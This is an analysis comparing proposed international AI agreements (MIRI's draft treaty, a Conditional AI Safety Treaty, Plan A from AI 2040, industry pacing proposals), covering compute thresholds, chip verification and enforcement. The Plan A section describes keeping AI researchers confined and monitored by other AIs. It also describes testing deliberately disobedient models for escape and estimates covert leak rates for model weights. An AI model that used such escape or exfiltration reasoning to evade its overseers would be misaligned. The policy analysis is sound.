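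| Response window | Must cover detection and sabotage | Must also cover any consultation the treaty requires |
| Participation | Any state able to sabotage a project, without its rivals' consent | States that agree to join |
| Enforcement | Sabotage, at each state's own discretion | Graduated penalties, perhaps ending in sabotage |

MAIM does not require a signed agreement, which is an advantage while Trump opposes international regulation. It also gives China a way to restrain the United States without first settling the dispute over chips. But it would do little about a danger that both governments failed to recognise, or about projects in a third country that neither had noticed. The only thing it offers states in return for restraint is freedom from attack.

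The two approaches overlap. MIRI's treaty allows sabotage as a last resort, and MAIM's supporters want inspections and advance explanations of what would trigger an attack. The more rivals agree on those triggers, the more MAIM resembles a treaty. An understanding about the most dangerous projects, such as fully automated AI research, could therefore be a first step for governments that are not ready to limit anything else. Each government would still have to convince the others that its own projects were permitted.

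## Full agreement proposals compared

When governments rely on sabotage, each decides for itself which of its rivals' projects are too dangerous. An agreement has to settle this in advance, and a full proposal must take a position on every parameter. Four sets of proposals from 2025 and 2026 differ most on how to treat a model that might be dangerous but has not yet harmed anyone. MIRI would forbid developers to train it. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would have auditors examine it. Under Plan A, the United States and China would let developers build it at an agreed speed. The AI industry's proposals would slow its arrival but mostly don't specify how.

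### A halt that could last decades

MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in November 2025, aims to postpone superintelligence until researchers know how to make it safe, which MIRI thinks could take decades. The draft defines a superintelligence as an AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can tell how close a model is to that point, so the draft legally presumes that any unauthorised training beyond its limits is an attempt to build one. An accuser would not have to prove what the developer intended.

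| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No oversight |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | The developer reports the run in advance, gives inspectors access to the code and data, and uses only techniques on an approved list |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, unless the coalition makes an exception for something like medicine or self-driving cars |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

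The ceiling is below the compute developers had already used to train some models on the market. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and MIRI counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 by mid-2025. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a precedent, since the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships under it. But many of these models have openly released weights that nobody can recall, so MIRI would let people keep using them. The limit of 10^23 FLOP is meant to stop anyone from substantially upgrading them.

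The draft is inconsistent about the middle band. Article IV requires written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the training site, and either can refuse. In the notes on the same article, the band requires reports but not approval. If approval is required, Washington and Beijing could each veto any medium-sized training run in the world, including those at the other country's universities. There could be a great many of these runs, since 10^22 FLOP takes one H100 only about 2,800 hours at the speed MIRI assumes. Negotiators would have to choose between the two versions, and the reporting version looks much easier to agree on.

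Members would have 120 days to move every group of chips with more combined computing power than 16 H100s into declared sites. They would then update their registers at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. MIRI checked whether the 16-chip threshold fits its training limits. It assumed 8-bit arithmetic at half of top speed, so each chip does about 2.5 times as much work as in the earlier examples. MIRI calculated the times for 16 chips in the first and last rows of this table, and the other times assume the same speed.

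| Limit in the draft | Time for 16 H100s | Time for 8 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring starts | 7.3 days | 15 days |
| 10^23 FLOP, the ceiling for further training | 73 days | 146 days |
| 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling for new models | 2 years | 4 years |

The chip line suits the main ceiling fairly well, because few violators would want to spend two years training a single model, but it does not suit the 10^23 FLOP ceiling for further training. Someone could download an open model trained with far more than 10^24 FLOP and break the lower ceiling in about ten weeks, using chips the draft does not require anyone to declare. MIRI accepts that it may have to lower the line to eight chips, but this would only double the time. To make the violation take two years, the line would have to be below two chips. Nobody could enforce that by searching buildings, so the draft would have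 to rely instead on restricting research and on people reporting what they knew.

MIRI also considered destroying the chips. A violator might then need a decade or more to rebuild the industry, which would give others plenty of time to respond. MIRI chose to preserve the chips so that people could keep using existing AI, and it accepts that this makes a breakout faster. Several clauses are meant to compensate. Operators would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify, and the Executive Council could cap yearly chip production.

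The draft also restricts chipmaking machines more than chips. Members could normally buy chips from each other, but each machine sale would need the Council's consensus, because a factory could keep supplying a state with chips for years after the state left the agreement. States outside the agreement could normally buy neither, which would give them a reason to join.

### Whether the ceiling and the coalition would last

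MIRI's draft depends most on its compute threshold remaining a good indicator of danger. MIRI thinks that if the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold a year, any tolerable verification system would last only a few years before ordinary computers became dangerous. It worries more about sudden advances, and cites an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress. An entirely different way of building AI might need so little compute that counting chips would no longer help.

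MIRI would therefore ban some research as well as large training runs. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could check on them through interviews, informants and intelligence. Inspectors would also check medium-sized runs for unapproved techniques, which would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research.

The most serious criticism is that these agreements may not last long enough. Astral Codex Ten, whose author contributed to Plan A, points out that START and New START together lasted a few decades and that the Iran deal barely lasted two years. If a halt collapses after several decades with the problem still unsolved, the race resumes where it left off, or might resume from a worse position because chips would probably have improved in the meantime.

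MIRI replies by criticising the shorter alternative, in which developers pause for a few years and have AI do the safety research. It argues that the first systems able to help might not be good enough to solve the safety problem, and more capable ones might not be trustworthy. MIRI accepts that the plan might work if a very careful developer carried it out, but calls it "an irresponsible gamble with immense stakes". This is a good reason to want more time, but it doesn't show that governments would maintain a halt for that long. The draft's staged version, which starts with confidence-building measures, might help the agreement begin, but the later stages would face the same problem.

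### Audits first, and a halt if necessary

In March 2025, Scholefield and colleagues proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which training runs above a compute threshold would trigger audits rather than an automatic ban. Auditors would examine the model and the developer's information security and corporate governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

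The threshold determines how much work the institutes would have. The proposals Scholefield and colleagues reviewed are far apart:

| Proposal | Lowest threshold | Time for 1,000 chips to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10^21 FLOP | 42 minutes |
| Tolga Bilge | 10^23 FLOP | 3 days |
| Robert Trager and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 29 days |
| PauseAI, a campaign group | 10^25 FLOP | Over 9 months |

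The times assume the same speed as the earlier examples. At the lowest threshold, the institutes would have to audit university projects, while at the highest they could concentrate on a few companies. Some of these proposals also have a second threshold, above which only a joint international laboratory could develop AI. Bilge would let such a laboratory work above 10^23 FLOP and ban all development above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would leave development to the companies and rely on the institutes to stop them when necessary.

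The treaty could start with existing institutes, and if fears about AI turned out to be exaggerated, its members would have lost only the cost of the audits. Getting China and the United States to participate would be harder. Scholefield and colleagues list institutes in Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada, but none in China. The Chinese government would need to give a Chinese institute real power over companies such as DeepSeek, and both countries would have to accept that an international network could halt their leading projects.

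Whether the treaty works depends mainly on whether auditors can recognise a dangerous model. MIRI gives the best argument against relying on them to do so. Nobody can reliably predict when a model will develop a dangerous ability, so developers who wait for danger to appear before stopping may stop too late. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control how people use it as well as how developers train new ones, which would require much more intrusive measures.

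Scholefield and colleagues accept much of this. They acknowledge that testers cannot anticipate every way AI might cause harm, and that test results cannot provide complete confidence. Their proposal therefore combines three kinds of audit and keeps the structure flexible enough to change as research improves. This would help in some cases. For example, if testers overlooked a model's ability to design weapons, good security might still prevent the model from being stolen. Security is less reassuring if the model causes harm from inside the laboratory, perhaps before testers have finished.

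### Advancing together under a moving ceiling

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, released in July 2026, presents Plan A as a story. It follows the United States and China year by year through an agreement that delays superintelligence until 2040. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without an agreement. The AI Futures Project calls the story a recommendation, not a prediction, but considers the events plausible enough to aim for.

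In the scenario, the two governments reach an agreement in the late 2020s. They take joint control of new chips, track down the existing ones and put nearly all of them in licensed data centres that each side can audit. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to prepare. In the early 2030s, the two countries raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities. They pause in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as capable as the most talented humans. They allow more capable systems around 2040, once they are confident that AI will do what people intend.

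Plan A is the opposite of MIRI's draft in several ways. Companies would go on training new models and selling access to them, the number of chips would keep growing, and research would be public, so dozens of companies around the world could catch up with the leaders. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Semafor.

Plan A offers China more than a freeze would, because it would enforce a tie instead of preserving the American lead. Other countries would have little say in decisions, but they would get data centres, access to the AI and a share of the wealth it produced. The United States, as the leader, would give up more, and its government would have to value safety enough to help its main competitor catch up.

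During the pause, the two governments would have millions or even billions of AI workers do the safety research. MIRI considers this plan a gamble. Its supporters do not assume that the AIs are trustworthy and would keep them confined. Guards would search everyone who entered or left the data centres, and AIs from other companies and countries would monitor the work. Researchers would also create deliberately disobedient models under strict conditions to test whether they could escape.

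According to Astral Codex Ten, the data centres' outside connections would be so slow that sending out a model's weights would take decades. For a one-terabyte model to take 20 years to leave, hidden data could escape at no more than about 13,000 bits a second. In the worst case that Cankaya and colleagues considered, a very large site could leak about 3,000 times that rate within its ordinary answers. A site that did only research could perhaps stay within that limit, but one that also served millions of customers would need almost perfect checks on its traffic.

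### Disputes over Plan A

The two countries would enforce Plan A by leaving their data centres open to attack by each other. The AI Futures Project calls this "mutually assured compute destruction". It resembles Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, except that the two sides would create the vulnerability on purpose. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that this vulnerability might make a crisis more dangerous. Nuclear deterrence is relatively stable because some weapons would survive a first strike and allow retaliation. Vulnerable data centres would not survive, so during a false alarm each government might rush to destroy or seize the other's before losing its own.

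Friedman also objects that the plan treats the countries hosting this equipment as convenient locations and ignores their own interests. Friedman does not rule out working with China, and mentions notifications, managed access to declared civilian data centres and shared tests for particular dangers. Those measures would avoid the incentive to strike first, but would also remove much of the punishment meant to deter both sides from cheating.

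*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A is only half a deal, because it explains in detail how governments would see each other's compute but gives no procedure for making decisions. This omission is serious because the plan's ceiling is meant to move. If Washington thought the latest models were safe enough to raise the ceiling and Beijing disagreed, they would need a rule for what to do next. The obvious default is to leave the ceiling where it is, but a country that thought it was losing money or safety through the delay might leave the agreement. MIRI's draft at least has a voting rule, though it gives each power a veto.

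Plan A depends most on compute visibility. It forecasts that a secret project with the unfound 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to succeed, but the project could take less time if small numbers of chips can do more than expected. In an online discussion of *AI 2040*, one reader objected that researchers might discover and publish a method efficient enough to build superhuman AI on modest hardware. The reader proposed limiting advanced research to people with security clearances, placing Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones, and criminalizing the spread of the results.

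Another participant called this criticism overstated, because Plan A includes substantial efforts to slow algorithmic progress and relies mainly on additional compute. A third estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, which would make a breakthrough by a small laboratory unlikely. One of the plan's authors was open to stricter controls if there were enough political support, but worried that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks.

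The participants also questioned whether shared secrecy would work. If officials from both countries learned of an extremely efficient method, either government could use it in a hidden data centre. Secrecy would keep the method from criminals and smaller states, but not from the two governments most able to break the agreement. MIRI's draft would have the same problem if inspectors came across forbidden research. The reader's objection identifies a weakness in Plan A, but the remedy would do more to delay the discovery of such a method than to protect the agreement once it was found.

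Some participants preferred a compromise in which governments sharply restricted the supply of chips but did not try to stop research. One thought this alone could gain 15 to 30 years in many possible futures. The AI Futures Project also describes a much longer halt, Plan S, which one of its authors said might be even better than Plan A.

### What the AI industry has proposed

Two proposals came from inside the AI industry in 2026. In the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", employees of AI companies called on governments to "pace" the development of frontier AI. Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* followed in September and set out three steps: companies would allow independent evaluators to work inside them, the industry would coordinate the speed of progress, and countries would then cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Sam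 Altman promised that OpenAI would match it.

Embedded evaluators would help verify how companies use their chips, at least in companies that invite them in. They might learn about dangerous work much earlier than an inspector watching a power meter. The other two steps specify who should cooperate, but not what they should agree to. None of the three steps sets a threshold, a way to count other countries' chips, a response window or a penalty. A company that sent its evaluators away would damage its reputation but would not break a law or treaty.

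*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, examines the employees' letter and suggests what pacing could mean in practice. Governments would first define the point at which AI that does AI research poses severe risks. A company that passed that point would have incentives to shift resources from the most dangerous research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. This would restrict some of the same research as MIRI's draft, but through incentives within one country instead of an international ban.

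Fist and colleagues are not certain that pacing would do more good than harm, partly because governments might regulate badly. They therefore recommend preparations that would have few downsides if the danger never appeared. The Institute for Progress, where Fist and Khan work, proposes a consortium of government and industry to develop verification equipment, with prize competitions and a fully verifiable data centre. It also wants intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring foreign compute without the other country's help. MIRI's draft and Plan A would both need the verification equipment, so developing it would be useful whichever kind of agreement governments wanted.

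The industry proposals depend most on participation, because a company that slows down gains little safety if its competitors do not. Two days after Amodei's essay appeared, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) also advised readers not to rule out a slowdown by the two leaders. The harshest criticism came from Chinese state media, because Amodei wanted a global slowdown while the United States kept restricting China's chips.

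Fist and colleagues take the other side, arguing that a longer American lead would provide more time to manage the risks and more leverage in negotiations. The time is useful but limited. MIRI thinks that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. The lead gives Washington leverage only if Washington is willing to trade some of the lead away. If the restrictions are permanent, China has no reason to offer anything in return for lifting them.

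### The choices side by side

| Parameter | MIRI's draft | Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Plan A | Industry proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is restricted | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Development that auditors find too risky | AI above a shared capability ceiling | The speed of frontier development |
| Threshold | 10^24 FLOP, with monitoring from 10^22 | A compute line that triggers audits | A level of capability, which the two powers raise together | Open, though Fist and colleagues suggest one for automated research |
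| Compute visibility | Every group above 16 H100s in declared sites | Enough to find training runs above the line | About 98.5% of existing chips, and all new ones | Open |
| Verifiability of use | Inspectors, sensors and re-run work | Audits of models, security and governance | Joint audits of licensed data centres | Evaluators inside willing companies |
| Response window | Days to explain and inspect, with possible production caps to slow a breakout | An audit must find the danger in time for a pause | Over a decade for a hidden project, by its authors' estimate | Open |
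| Participation | The United States and China lead, and every state may join | States whose institutes form the network | The United States and China, with others as observers | Willing companies first, then states |
| Enforcement | Sanctions, then sabotage or force | Orders to pause development | Each side can destroy the other's chips | Reputation |
| Revision | Immediate changes for 30 days, then consensus | A structure that adapts to new research | A rising ceiling, with no decision procedure | Open |
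| Depends most on | Compute continuing to track danger | Audits that recognise danger | Hidden chips remaining few and weak | Rivals slowing down too |

MIRI's draft and Plan A have very different goals, but both begin with a register of existing chips and controls on new ones. Governments could take those first steps without deciding whether to halt development or continue it together. They would have to decide later, when they set the ceiling and the conditions for raising it.

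### If efficiency improves tenfold in a year

Suppose that within a year, developers find ways to train any given model with a tenth of the compute. This is much faster than the threefold yearly gain MIRI's draft assumes, but it is within the range of estimates in the section on thresholds, so it is a reasonable test of all four proposals.

Under MIRI's draft, honest developers could use the new methods in monitored runs only if the coalition added them to the approved list. Even then, a run at the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would only match what 10^25 FLOP achieves now. The largest runs have probably already passed 10^26 FLOP, so new models would still be well below the present frontier. A second year of equal progress would eliminate that margin.

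The chip threshold would become inadequate much sooner. Sixteen undeclared H100s could train a model as capable as a present-day 10^24 FLOP model in 73 days instead of two years. To restore the original margin, members would have to lower the threshold to fewer than two chips, worth about $50,000. Inspectors at the declared 10,000-chip site in the earlier example would also need about 1,000 random checks instead of 100 to have the same chance of detecting a forbidden run, because the run would need only a tenth of the compute.

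Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could lower the thresholds immediately, but the change would expire after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. If either refused, the old limits would return, even though they no longer gave the same protection.

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would start to miss dangerous models. A model that took just enough compute to require an audit at the start of the year would take a tenth as much by the end. With annual reviews, the threshold could become ten times too high. If the institutes revised it every two months, as Heim and Koessler's advice would suggest, it would never be more than about 1.5 times too high. They would then have to audit many smaller developers, and some countries might not have enough qualified staff. The tests would still be valid, because a model that can help someone make a weapon is equally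 dangerous however little compute it took to train.

Plan A's ceiling would not need to change, because it limits capability. Companies would reach it with fewer chips. The danger would be greatest during the pause, when declared projects would not be advancing. A secret project with 1.5% of a country's chips could do the work that takes 15% today, so the estimate that it would need more than a decade to succeed would have to be recalculated. If the new method came from public research, a violator could use it, but both governments would also learn that the response window had shrunk, which they might not discover in time if the method were secret. They could then search harder for hidden chips or end the pause early.

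In the industry proposals, an evaluator inside the company that made the discovery might know about it before any government. But unless the company had already agreed to slow down at a particular point, the evaluator could do little more than report it. A threshold based on automated research would still apply, since it does not depend on compute. Companies outside the arrangement could copy the method, and a company that had slowed down voluntarily would then have to decide whether to keep its promise.
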